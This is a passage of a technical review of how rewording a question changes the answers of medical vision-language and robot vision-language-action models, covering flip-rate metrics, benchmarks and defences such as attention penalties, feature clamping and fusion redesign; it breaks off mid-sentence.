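# Defences against paraphrase-induced errors in language and vision-language models

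## What paraphrase-induced errors are and how they are measured

A paraphrase-induced error is a wrong answer or action that an AI model produces because of how a request is worded, when the same model succeeds on another wording with the same meaning. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example from radiology. MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google that takes images and text, was shown a chest X-ray and asked "Is there pleural effusion?", meaning fluid around the lungs. It answered "yes", but when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray, it answered "no".

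The two answers differed in strength as well as direction. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured each by its margin, the model's log-probability for "yes" minus that for "no", so a positive margin means "yes". The margin was 8.75 for the original question, which made "yes" about 6,300 times as probable as "no", and -0.625 for the paraphrase, which made "no" a little under twice as probable as "yes". A paraphrase can therefore flip an answer that was far from borderline, although Sadanandan and Behzadan chose this case as an illustration and most shifts are far smaller.

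### How the wording reaches the answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A vision-language model (VLM) also has an image encoder, which divides the image into patches and computes vectors for them. In MedGemma-4B, the encoder produces 256 image tokens, which form a 16 by 16 grid covering the X-ray, and the model places them before the question's tokens. The whole sequence then passes through 34 layers, each of which revises the vectors.

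Attention is the operation by which one position in the sequence draws on the others. For position *i*, a layer computes a weight for every position *j* that it can draw on:

a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

The vectors q_i and k_j come from the current states at the two positions, and d is their dimension. The layer then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Replacing "effusion" with "fluid" changes the vectors at that position, as well as the weights from later words to that position and to the image patches. These changes carry through every layer above.

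Cross-modal fusion is the part of a model's design that combines text and image representations. MedGemma-4B fuses them by sending both kinds of token through the same layers. Some other models keep two separate encoders and compare only their final outputs, while others add layers that feed image information into the text representations.

At the end the model computes a logit, an unnormalised score, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Since that sum is the same for "yes" and "no", it cancels, and the margin is simply the difference between two logits z:

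m(x, q) = log p(yes | x, q) − log p(no | x, q) = z_yes − z_no

with x for the image and q for the question. Nothing in this arithmetic forces two questions with the same meaning to produce the same margin. If they do, training has brought it about.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) works in much the same way but outputs movements. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of voting over paraphrases on robot models, describes two designs. OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins and outputs the chosen bins as vocabulary tokens. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, computes eight consecutive actions at once as continuous numbers. In both designs, the robot queries the model repeatedly as the scene changes, with the same instruction each time, so an unlucky wording can cause errors at every step of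 an episode.

Several of the defences retrain such models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which avoids updating billions of weights. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA

The rank r is the narrow dimension of B and A, and α is a scaling constant. A 2,560 by 2,560 matrix has about 6.6 million entries, while for a rank-16 addition to it, B and A together have 81,920. For MedGemma-4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained 4.38 million parameters, about 0.1% of the model.

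### Counting flips

The usual measure is the flip rate, which has two versions that papers do not always distinguish. The question-level flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer. The pair-level flip rate is the share of all question-paraphrase pairs in which the paraphrase changes the answer. For a single question with four paraphrases, one of which changes the answer, the question-level rate is 100% and the pair-level rate is 25%.

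The question-level rate also rises with the number of paraphrases tried. In *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of chest X-ray questions (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), MedGemma-4B's question-level rate was 12.4% on questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% with four and 18.2% with five, while its pair-level rate stayed at about 4.8%. If each pair flipped independently with that probability, the question-level rates would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that flips are concentrated in certain questions.

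Both versions compare paraphrases with a designated original. If one of five wordings gets a different answer from the rest, the pair-level rate is therefore 25% when that wording is a paraphrase but 100% when it is the original. Comparing every wording with every other gives 40% in either case, because four of the ten pairs include the odd wording. On a subset of 500 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that such a symmetric measure correlated at 0.94 with their flip rate and ranked the models in the same order, so the choice of measure makes little difference in practice.

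The margin difference, |m − m′|, detects instability that a flip rate misses. In the pleural effusion case it is 9.375. A fall in the margin from 8 to 3 is a large change that leaves the answer the same. An answer can also flip after a very small change, such as from 0.2 to −0.2. On 158 yes/no questions about X-rays from a Boston hospital, MedGemma-4B had a flip rate of 14.6% and a mean margin difference of 1.63. The measure requires the model's token probabilities and is meaningful only when there are two competing answers.

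For classification and similar tasks, researchers often insert every example into a template, a fixed wording of the task, and repeat the test with other templates. The best-to-worst template gap is the accuracy with the best template minus the accuracy with the worst. This gap can be small even when changing the template changes many answers. Suppose two templates each yield 80 correct answers to the same 100 yes/no questions. The gap is zero, but if the errors fall on different questions, the answers differ on 40 of them.

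None of these measures is a measure of correctness. When a yes/no question has one right answer, a flip proves that one of the two replies is wrong without showing which. The absence of a flip proves nothing, because a model that answers "yes" to everything never flips. (Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests with blank and swapped images show that this worry is practical.)

Results can also vary by chance. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) takes two terms from psychometrics: test-retest reliability, how far results vary when the same prompt runs again, and parallel-forms reliability, how far they vary between versions of a prompt that differ only in seemingly irrelevant details. If a model's answer changes between two wordings, that is evidence about wording only if the model would have given the same answer again to the same wording. For PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore ran the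 local models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. When Li and colleagues ran one configuration of the robot model OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting states, 4% of the episodes ended differently. Noise of that size hides small effects of paraphrasing on success rates.

### How often rewording changes the outcome

PSF-Med is the largest of the medical tests. Sadanandan and Behzadan drew 9,785 chest X-rays from collections in Boston, Spain and Vietnam (MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and VinDr-CXR) and assembled 26,850 questions about them, four fifths of which ask whether some finding is present. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question. GPT-5-mini then checked every pair and was instructed to keep a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. That left 92,856 paraphrases, about 3.5 per question.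 To test this filter, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 500 pairs, and it agreed with GPT-5-mini in 91.6% of cases.

Pair-level flip rates on this filtered set were as follows.

| Model | Boston | Spain | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | – | 12.4% |
| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
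| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-5-mini (500 hardest questions) | 19.3% | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (500 hardest questions) | 22.8% | – | – |

The paper's headline range starts lower, at about 3%, because it includes versions of MedGemma-4B that the authors fine-tuned with LoRA. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma model flipped more often than the 4-billion one on two of the three collections, so size did not help within that family. The figures for the two general-purpose models come from questions selected because many models flip on them, so they are not comparable with the other rows. Both models are also small and from an earlier generation.

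The kind of rewording mattered about as much as the model. Replacing a term with a synonym ("pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung") flipped 6 to 8% of answers, and rearranging the sentence flipped 10 to 15%. The highest rates, 25 to 35%, came from changes labelled "negation-adjacent", such as turning "Is there X?" into "Can X be identified?", a difference a reader would hardly notice.

Robots fare worse with paraphrased instructions. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. In its LIBERO-Goal suite, all ten tasks begin from the same scene, so only the instruction determines what the robot should do. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turned the ten instructions into 4,092 paraphrases, varying the words for the action and the object independently. It tested seven VLA configurations with between 0.6 and 7.5 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on LIBERO's own instructions.

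Success rates fell in every case, by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. The two models with the best scores on the original wording had the smallest and largest drops. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fell from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter from 98.2% to 46.3%. Testing them only on the training instructions would have shown almost no difference between them. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks barely changed its drop (32.4 points against 33.2).

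Replacing object names caused most of the drop in success. Paraphrases that replaced an object's name, even with a common synonym, had success rates 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points lower than those that kept the name. Kim and colleagues report a success rate of 90.8% for "carefully turn on the stove", 71.8% for "turn on the range", and 33.2% for "Is the range hot yet?", which uses the synonym and also replaces the command with a hint. They attribute the difference to training instructions that use exactly one name for each object, and to tabletop scenes that allow so few actions that a model can often choose the right one whatever the verb.

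The robots' movements support this reading. Kim and colleagues used dynamic time warping, a method that aligns two sequences running at different speeds, to compare the arm's path in each failed attempt with the average path of successful ones. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of the failures strayed further from the average than any successful attempt had. In most failures the arm was making a different movement altogether, which points to a failure to identify the task. The robots rarely fumbled their grip on the right object.

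VLMs can also serve as reward models for robots, scoring a robot's progress from a recording and a description of its goal. Engineers use these scores as a training signal. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 verified paraphrases of their goals, about nine per recording. Rewording the goal changed the scores substantially and could turn the verdict on identical behaviour from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce the problem, but reward models trained specifically on robot trajectories were much more stable. Such errors may do more harm than a single wrong answer because a robot trained on the scores learns from all of them.

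The closest evidence for the strongest current models comes from *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When scoring required consistent success across repeated runs and the variants in a family, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the top score to GPT-6.2 Astra.

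The difference does not measure sensitivity to wording alone. Faisal notes that the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, so many are new questions rather than paraphrases. Chance alone would also produce much of the fall, since four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, all succeed only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five test models had failed, which makes the set harder than everyday use. The result does show that the best models of late 2026 are still unreliable on some easy tasks, mostly visual ones (visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers). How much of that unreliability is due to paraphrase is still unknown.

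### Why the rates differ between studies

Published flip rates for MedGemma-4B range from 0.16% to 42.4%, and all of them come from Sadanandan and Behzadan. The lowest is a pair-level rate for PSF-Med in the LoRA paper. The highest is for the Spanish X-rays, in a second set of results in the PSF-Med paper; the filtered pair-level rate for those X-rays is 13.1%. The unit of counting explains only part of the spread. In the second set, MedGemma-27B flips less often than MedGemma-4B on the Boston images (8.1% against 15.6%), but in the filtered results it flips more often (10.6% against 6.7%). A change of unit would not normally reverse the order of two models, so the underlying pairs probably differ, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without both its unit and its paraphrase set.

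In robotics, the treatment of object names accounts for a large difference in how far performance drops under paraphrase. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points with LIBERO-Para's paraphrases but 10.4 with those of Li and colleagues. Their generator preserved every reference to an object, which excluded the change that Kim and colleagues found most harmful. Large drops can still occur when object names are kept, as the original OpenVLA lost 36.8 points on the same suite with Li and colleagues' paraphrases.

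These numbers are meaningful only if the paraphrases keep the meaning of the original question. If a rewording changes what is being asked, the study counts a correct change of answer as an error. Negation is an obvious way for this to happen, because "Is X absent?" calls for the opposite answer to "Is there X?", and a model that writes thousands of paraphrases will produce such pairs. In PSF-Med, the automatic check rejected 93.3% of the negation rewordings, which Sadanandan and Behzadan moved to a separate adversarial set.

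The reported rejection rate of 93.3% does not fit the count of 16,714 negation paraphrases that passed the check. At that rate, GPT-4 would have had to write about 250,000 negation paraphrases, but its entire output, at six paraphrases per question, was about 161,000. Some of the pairs behind the high flip rates for negation may therefore be ones that the check should have removed. The flip rates for synonyms and rearranged sentences are more reliable.

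Li and colleagues applied a stricter test to their own paraphrases, which an automatic judge had already approved. One author labelled all 240 paraphrases used in the experiments, without knowing their type or suite. For each, the question was whether a robot that did exactly what the training instruction said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said. The author judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. That is a high rate for a set that had passed a filter, although the labels come from one person who knew the hypotheses, and they include no reasons.

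Removing the doubtful pairs lowers the measured losses by only a few points, so most of the loss is real. On LIBERO-Goal, the original OpenVLA lost 31.8 points on the paraphrases judged equivalent and 55.8 on those judged to change the task. For OpenVLA-OFT, the losses were 8.6 and 17.3 points.

LIBERO-Para did much better in its own check. Fifteen people judged 205 of its pairs, and a majority accepted 204. When at least twelve of the fifteen had to agree, 183 passed, and the disputes were mainly over commands recast as statements or hints, like the question about the hot range. The standard used may partly explain the contrast with the other study. Kim and colleagues asked whether the paraphrase would lead to the same successful behaviour in the given scene, so a vague noun such as "vessel" can pass when only one object on the table could sensibly be meant. That seems a fair test for a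 robot that can see the table, but it would be too lenient for a radiology question, where the doubt is about what the image shows.

### The defences in outline

Each defence depends on where its designers think the fault lies. Researchers who blame incidental words try to constrain attention or edit the model's internal features, while those who blame the way the model combines text and images redesign that step. Others see a gap in the training data and train the model on paraphrases. Voting, canonicalisation and abstention leave the model unchanged and act on its questions or answers. The defences also differ in their practical demands. A hospital that rents a model through an interface cannot retrain it, and a robot that must act several times a second cannot easily make four queries per action.

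| Defence | What it changes | Needs the weights? | Needs labels? | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularising attention | How the model distributes attention, through a training penalty | Yes | Usually, for the main task | Once, in training |
| Editing internal features | Selected internal states while the model runs | Yes | No answer labels, but known flips to locate the feature | Once to find the feature, then a little on every query |
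| Redesigning fusion | The parts that combine text and image | Yes | Usually | Once, in training |
| Training on paraphrases | The range of wordings in the training data | Yes | Yes, though paraphrases reuse existing ones | Once, in training |
| Consistency loss | The penalty for different outputs on two paraphrases | Yes | Not for the penalty itself; usually for a loss trained alongside it | Once, in training |
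| Contrastive loss | The distances between internal representations | Yes | It needs to know which inputs share a meaning | Once, in training |
| Voting | The number of wordings per question | No | No | On every query |
| Canonicalisation | The question, before the model receives it | No | No, but a set of standard wordings | On every query |
| Abstention | Which answers reach the user | Often not | Usually, to set the threshold | Once for the threshold, then on every query |

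## Regularising attention and editing internal features

Le, Le and colleagues (2022) point out in *Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors* that the only training signal for attention is the correct answer, which arrives at the very end of the computation. If a model gets the right answer while drawing on the wrong part of the image, ordinary training does nothing to correct it. Such a model may answer familiar wordings correctly, but a new wording changes the attention weights, and nothing keeps them on the relevant evidence. Regularising attention addresses this by training the attention itself, so that "effusion" and "fluid" both lead to the same patches at the base of the lungs.

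### Two kinds of penalty

A training penalty needs attention in the form of a map. For each image patch *j*, let A_j be the share of the question's attention that goes to that patch:

A_j(x, q) = exp(u · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(u · k_l / √d)

This is the usual attention formula, except that a single query vector u summarises the whole question and the sum runs over image patches only, so the shares add up to one.

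A *reference penalty* compares this map with another map, R, that marks where the evidence is. R can come from boxes that people drew, or from a grounding model, which finds the image region that a phrase describes. Training then minimises

L = L_task + λ · Σ_j R_j log(R_j / A_j)

L_task is the usual loss for wrong answers or actions. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two maps. It is zero when they match and grows when the model gives little attention to patches that R marks. If R puts a quarter of its weight on each of four patches and the model gives each of them 5%, the divergence is log 5, or about 1.6. A larger λ favours a closer match over task performance.

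A *pair penalty* needs no reference. It takes two paraphrases, q and q′, with the same correct answer y, and penalises any difference between their maps:

L = L_task(x, q, y) + L_task(x, q′, y) + (λ / 2) · [KL(A(x, q) ‖ A(x, q′)) + KL(A(x, q′) ‖ A(x, q))]

The two task losses train the model to answer both wordings correctly. The bracket contains the KL divergence in each direction, so neither wording is treated as the standard. This more directly expresses the idea that paraphrases should lead to the same evidence. But two attention maps incur no penalty if they are wrong in the same way, or if both spread attention evenly over the whole image.

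No published experiment seems to have tested the pair penalty on paraphrases. The existing evidence is about reference penalties, and most of it comes from work done for other purposes.

### From human maps to grounding models

Researchers began to supervise attention in visual question answering around 2018, using maps of the regions that people considered relevant. HINT, a 2019 method, used such maps to supervise a related measure, the sensitivity of the answer to small changes in each region. It penalised the model when the ranking of regions by sensitivity differed from the human ranking. HINT produced large gains on VQA-CPv2, a dataset where the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so guessing from the question alone fails.

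*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) then trained the same model with the human maps, with inverted maps that marked the irrelevant regions, and with random maps. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 48.2% with the human maps, 48.0% with the inverted maps and 48.1% with the random ones. A penalty that used no map and pushed every answer's score towards zero on 1% of the training data raised accuracy to 48.9%. The penalty had weakened the model's habit of guessing from the question, and it hardly mattered which regions the maps marked. On ordinary data, where such guessing still helps, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

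Le and colleagues replaced human maps with grounding-based attention priors. Their system splits the question into phrases, finds the image regions that match each noun phrase, and uses these matches both to train the model's attention and to adjust it when the model answers. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. Priors containing no information also raised accuracy, to 63.7% with a uniform map and 63.6% with a random one, so about a third of the small gain did not depend on finding the right region.

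Several newer methods apply reference penalties to current VLMs. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) averages the KL penalty over the model's layers. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) adds a special token before the model's reasoning begins and supervises that token's attention with boxes around the relevant evidence. *FOCUS* (2026) combines a box-based attention loss with LoRA. These methods are designed for visual reasoning and object localisation, and whether they reduce paraphrase-induced errors remains an open question.

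### Direct tests on paraphrases

The most informative test is in Le's doctoral thesis, *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2021), which contains an earlier version of the grounding-based method. Le used VQA-Rephrasings, a set of about 40,000 questions about photographs, each with three human-written rewordings. The training loss had one KL penalty for attention to image regions and another for attention to the question's words. Le also changed the model to build up a question's meaning along a grammatical parse tree instead of word by word. Le reasoned that rewordings often differ in word order but share much of their grammatical structure.

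Le applied the method to three models of the time. The table shows accuracy on the reworded questions, with the drop from accuracy on the original questions in brackets.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention penalties only | Penalties and parse tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 54.7% (7.7 points) | 55.1% (7.6) | 55.7% (7.1) |
| MACNet | 56.0% (7.5) | 56.2% (7.6) | 56.7% (7.4) |
| LOGNet | 56.0% (7.6) | 56.1% (7.7) | 56.6% (7.4) |

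The penalties alone raised accuracy on reworded questions by 0.1 to 0.4 points, but they raised it about as much on the originals, so rewording still caused about the same drop. The drop shrank slightly only when Le added the parse tree, which changes how the model reads language and has little to do with where it attends. In the UpDn model with the parse tree, penalising only the attention to words gave 54.6%, marginally worse than leaving the model unchanged, while penalising only the attention to the image gave 55.4%.

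Le reports a much larger advantage, about three points on reworded questions, over a rival method that trains for consistency. Most of that comes from a stronger baseline, because Le's unmodified UpDn already scored 2.1 points above the rival's published result. The comparison also doesn't include random maps, so even the small gains might not depend on the maps being correct.

These models are small by current standards, but a recent robot study found much the same. Pani and Yang (*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026) trained a robot model's attention to match human gaze. Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so they used a separate network to predict where a person watching the scene would look. They averaged its heatmaps over neighbouring video frames, converted them to one value per image patch, and applied a reference penalty to the last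 layer of the part of the model that combines vision and language. The robot needs no gaze data after training.

On LIBERO-Spatial, the LIBERO suite whose tasks depend on where objects are, success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. Pani and Yang also tested reworded instructions. The regularised model still did better than the ordinary one, but rewording lowered both models' success by about the same amount. The regularised model's lead after rewording is useful in practice, but it reflects a higher starting point and is not evidence that the penalty corrects the fault its supporters intend it to.

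### Hallucination and the balance between text and image

Attention interventions have worked better on other faults. *See Fair, Speak Truth* (Azeez, Deria and colleagues, 2026) targets hallucination, meaning descriptions of objects that are not in the image. Its method leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts attention while the model writes, reducing it for large, dominant objects and raising it for rare ones that an object detector is confident about. With the VLM LLaVA-1.5, the method lowered a standard hallucination score from 48.0 to 39.7.

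Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, studied models that favour text over images. They gave a model a picture and a description that contradicted it, and checked whether the model reported the conflict. Adding a constant to the attention scores of the neglected input, before the softmax, raised detection by 18%. On two hard visual benchmarks, the same adjustment improved performance by only 1% and 2%.

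These results are causal because the researchers changed attention and the outputs changed with it. But they concern how much attention an input or an object receives under one fixed wording. A model could give images the right amount of attention and still respond differently to "effusion" and "fluid".

### Attention in flipped and stable cases

The main support for regularising attention to prevent paraphrase errors in a current medical model is a correlation in PSF-Med. Sadanandan and Behzadan took 200 cases from the Spanish X-ray collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormal findings. They measured how much of MedGemma-4B's attention to the image, averaged over layers 10 to 20, fell inside the boxes. The share was 8.4% in cases where a paraphrase flipped the answer and 14.2% in stable cases.

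It is not entirely clear what these percentages measure. The main text defines them as the share of attention weight inside the box, but an appendix defines them as the share of the box that the most-attended tenth of the image covers. Under the appendix's definition, a randomly placed tenth would cover 10% of a box on average, so attention would be slightly worse than random in the flipped cases and only modestly better in the stable cases.

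On either definition, the result is what supporters of regularisation would expect, but it falls well short of showing that regularisation would help. The theory says that rewording a question moves the attention, but the result comes from comparing different questions. Testing the theory would require comparing the attention maps for both wordings of the same question. The size or faintness of the finding could also produce the correlation. A small or faint finding occupies few patches and attracts little attention, and it also leaves the model close to undecided, so any change of wording can change the answer. Forcing more attention onto a faint finding would not make it clearer. Sadanandan and Behzadan warn that more attention to the abnormality would not remove every flip, because an ambiguous shadow can support different answers depending on how a question frames it.

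Researchers have also long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they often do not, because very different weights could produce almost the same prediction in text classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that such alternative weights prove little when researchers construct them separately for each example, outside the model's normal training, and that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

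A defence that changes attention weights may not change what information the model uses, because a large weight on a position that holds little information contributes little. Text positions also take in information from the image in lower layers, and later layers can then get it from those positions without attending to the image.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robots on pairs of tasks in which an irrelevant visual cue, such as the camera angle, gave away which task to do. They then swapped the cues to see whether the robots followed the instruction or the cue. Penalising attention to the image raised language's measured share of attention above 90%, yet two widely used robot models, π0 and π0.5, followed the cue in 68% and 79% of trials. The experiment tested visual shortcuts rather than paraphrases, but it shows that changing a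 model's attention does not reliably control which input it acts on.

### Finding a feature and switching it off

A more direct approach skips attention and looks for the internal signal that changes with the wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They used one from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection that Google trained on Gemma, the language model underlying MedGemma. It approximates the state x after a given layer as

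x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i w_i

where b is a constant vector, w_i is the direction of feature *i*, and f_i is its activation, meaning how strongly the feature is present. An activation below a learned threshold becomes exactly zero. At layer 17 of MedGemma-4B, x has 2,560 numbers and the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active for any one token. The hope is that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Because the autoencoder came from the general model, Sadanandan and Behzadan checked that it still worked on the medical one, and it reproduced about 99.7% of the variance in the internal states on both medical and general text.

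They began by collecting 158 clear flips on the Boston X-rays and computing the features at the last token of each wording. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most. In the pleural effusion example, its activation was 0 for the original question and 268 for the paraphrase. Across the cases, the size of the change in its activation correlated at 0.71 with the shift in the margin.

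To find out whether the feature caused the shifts, they used activation patching, which alters an internal state partway through the computation and lets the model finish from there. For each flip they ran the paraphrase and, at layer 17, removed the difference in this one feature:

x_patched = x_para − (f_para − f_orig) · w

In the pleural effusion case, the margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0, which restored the "yes" and recovered 28% of the drop from the original 8.75. Patching ten other features in the same case recovered 8% on average.

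Across all 158 flips, patching recovered an average of 44.8% of the lost margin and reversed 23 answers. In 43 cases it recovered less than a quarter of the margin, mostly because Feature 3818 had changed little between the wordings. On 158 pairs without a flip, the same operation moved the margin by only 0.03 on average. These results are good evidence that the feature contributes to some flips and that much of the problem has other causes.

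Patching is a diagnostic tool, since it requires knowing which wording was the original. As a defence, Sadanandan and Behzadan used clamping, which sets the feature to zero for every question:

x_clamped = x − f · w

The model computes its state at layer 17 as usual, the encoder reads the activation of Feature 3818, and the software subtracts that feature's contribution before the remaining layers run. This adds about 12 milliseconds to an answer that takes 624. The table also includes a control that clamps a feature of similar strength that does not predict flips, and a test that combines the intervention with canonicalisation, in which a program first rewrites each question into a standard form.

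| Intervention | Boston: flip rate | Boston: accuracy | Spain: flip rate | Spain: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Control feature clamped | 15.4% | 78.1% | 42.2% | 69.0% |
| Feature 3818 clamped | 10.8% | 76.9% | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| Feature 3818 clamped, with canonicalisation | 9.2% | 76.1% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

(The starting rates come from PSF-Med's second, higher set of results.)

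Clamping removed 31% of the flips on the Boston images and 20% on the Spanish ones. The Spanish result is encouraging because the researchers had found the feature using only Boston cases. Clamping helped most with "negation-adjacent" rewordings, where the flip rate fell from 28.4% to 17.6%, and least with synonyms, where it fell from 7.2% to 5.8%. The answers also depended slightly more on the image. When a blank picture replaced the X-ray, 63.1% of answers stayed the same, down from 66.4% without clamping.

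Clamping reduced accuracy by 1.3 points in Boston and 1.5 in Spain. These losses are small, but they count against clamping as a defence against errors, because removing a flip helps a patient only if the model settles on the correct answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure whether the extra errors were missed findings or false alarms, a distinction that matters a great deal in radiology.

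Features other than 3818 also affect flips. Clamping any one of four others that change strongly between wordings reduced flips by at least 18%. Feature 3818 sits at layer 17, but Sadanandan and Behzadan later found that training early layers with LoRA stabilised the margin more than training the layers around layer 17.

### What Feature 3818 responds to

The two papers interpret the feature differently. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan describe it as a formality detector that makes the model more reluctant to say "yes". For example, its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" (an enlarged heart) and 23 for "Big heart?". In the LoRA paper, they reject the contrast between formal and casual language, although the introduction still uses it, and conclude that the feature separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. In that paper, activation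 averaged 344.5 for four presence questions, while four exclusion questions, including the quite formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?", all gave exactly zero.

The measurements conflict, as do the labels. PSF-Med gives a range of 0 to 50 for questions of the form "Does this show X?", whereas the LoRA paper reports 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?". Neither label explains the pleural effusion example. "Is there pleural effusion?" is at least as clinical as "Is pleural fluid present?", and both ask about presence, yet one leaves the feature at zero and the other activates it strongly. A handful of prompts per category, and a single image in the LoRA paper's test, are not enough to choose between the labels or rule out a third.

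Clamping a feature can reduce flips even if nobody knows what the feature means, but its meaning determines what else the clamp removes. If Feature 3818 tracks formality, losing it should do little harm, since a doctor's tone doesn't affect what an X-ray shows. If it separates presence from exclusion, the clamp erases part of a distinction the model needs for reversed questions such as "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?". The reported flip rates would not reveal that damage, because the paraphrase set is meant to leave out such questions. A hospital considering the clamp would need to test it on exclusion questions first.

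## Redesigning how language and vision are combined

Attention penalties and clamps work within a model's existing structure. Other researchers think that the structure is at fault and that language has to enter the model in a different way. They make two separate criticisms of standard designs.

A model may rely mostly on the image. When training data pair almost every scene with a single task, for example, a robot model can learn what to do from the camera alone and hardly needs the instruction. A model may also use the language but depend on its specific wording. It encodes the words together with the image, and the part that generates the output learns to respond to the exact vectors that the training sentences produce.

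The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because a robot that ignored its instructions altogether would behave identically under every paraphrase. The image's dominance can explain paraphrase errors only if the instruction still has some influence, enough to outweigh the image when the wording is familiar but not when it is unfamiliar.

### Where wording can do damage

Many current models put image and text tokens in one sequence. If each position can attend only to earlier ones and the image comes first, the question doesn't affect the image vectors. In the robot model π0.5, image tokens also attend to the instruction, so rewording the instruction changes how the model represents both the scene and the sentence.

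A second design keeps two streams and connects them by cross-attention, in which positions in one stream draw on vectors from the other. Language then enters only at certain layers, and a shift in its vectors causes errors there. CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with text, keeps the image and text encoders entirely separate. Each produces a single vector in a shared space, and the model scores a match by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Rewording the text can't change the image vector, but one vector has to represent the whole sentence, and changing it changes the score of every image.

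Many robot models add an action module, a smaller network that turns a VLM's internal states into movements. The module learns from a limited set of instructions, so unfamiliar wording can produce states unlike any in its training.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared two ways of connecting a VLM to an action module. In π0.5, the action module shares attention with the VLM, while in GR00T N1.7 it has its own cross-attention layers, only some of which attend to the words. They altered instructions from LIBERO and restored the original internal states one layer at a time. In GR00T, the effects of restoring them rose and fell with the placement of the cross-attention layers, whereas in π0.5 they were strongest in the earliest layers and a few later ones. More abstract words affected both models fairly little, but reversed directions,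 such as "left" for "right", affected them strongly. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link to architecture as a hypothesis, because the two models differ in other ways too. They also measured errors in predicted movements at single moments, which may not translate into failed tasks.

### Separating what the image predicts from what the instruction adds

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) first tested how much robots need their instructions by comparing a model trained without instructions to the same model trained normally. On 24 household tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, the model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the normal one 47.8%. On three of LIBERO's four suites, the model without instructions succeeded between 86.0% and 99.6% of the time. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared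 with 97.4% for the normal model.

This shows that most of these tests barely require language. It doesn't show that a model trained with instructions ignores them, and the normal model clearly used its instructions on LIBERO-Goal.

Lian and colleagues explain the danger with Bayes' rule. For an action a, an image v and an instruction ℓ,

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) · p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v)

The term p(a | v) is a vision-only prior: how likely each action is in this scene, whatever the instruction. If the image already determines the instruction, the action adds no information about it, so p(ℓ | a, v) is about equal to p(ℓ | v). The two cancel, and the policy reduces to the prior. To prevent this, LangForce aims to increase

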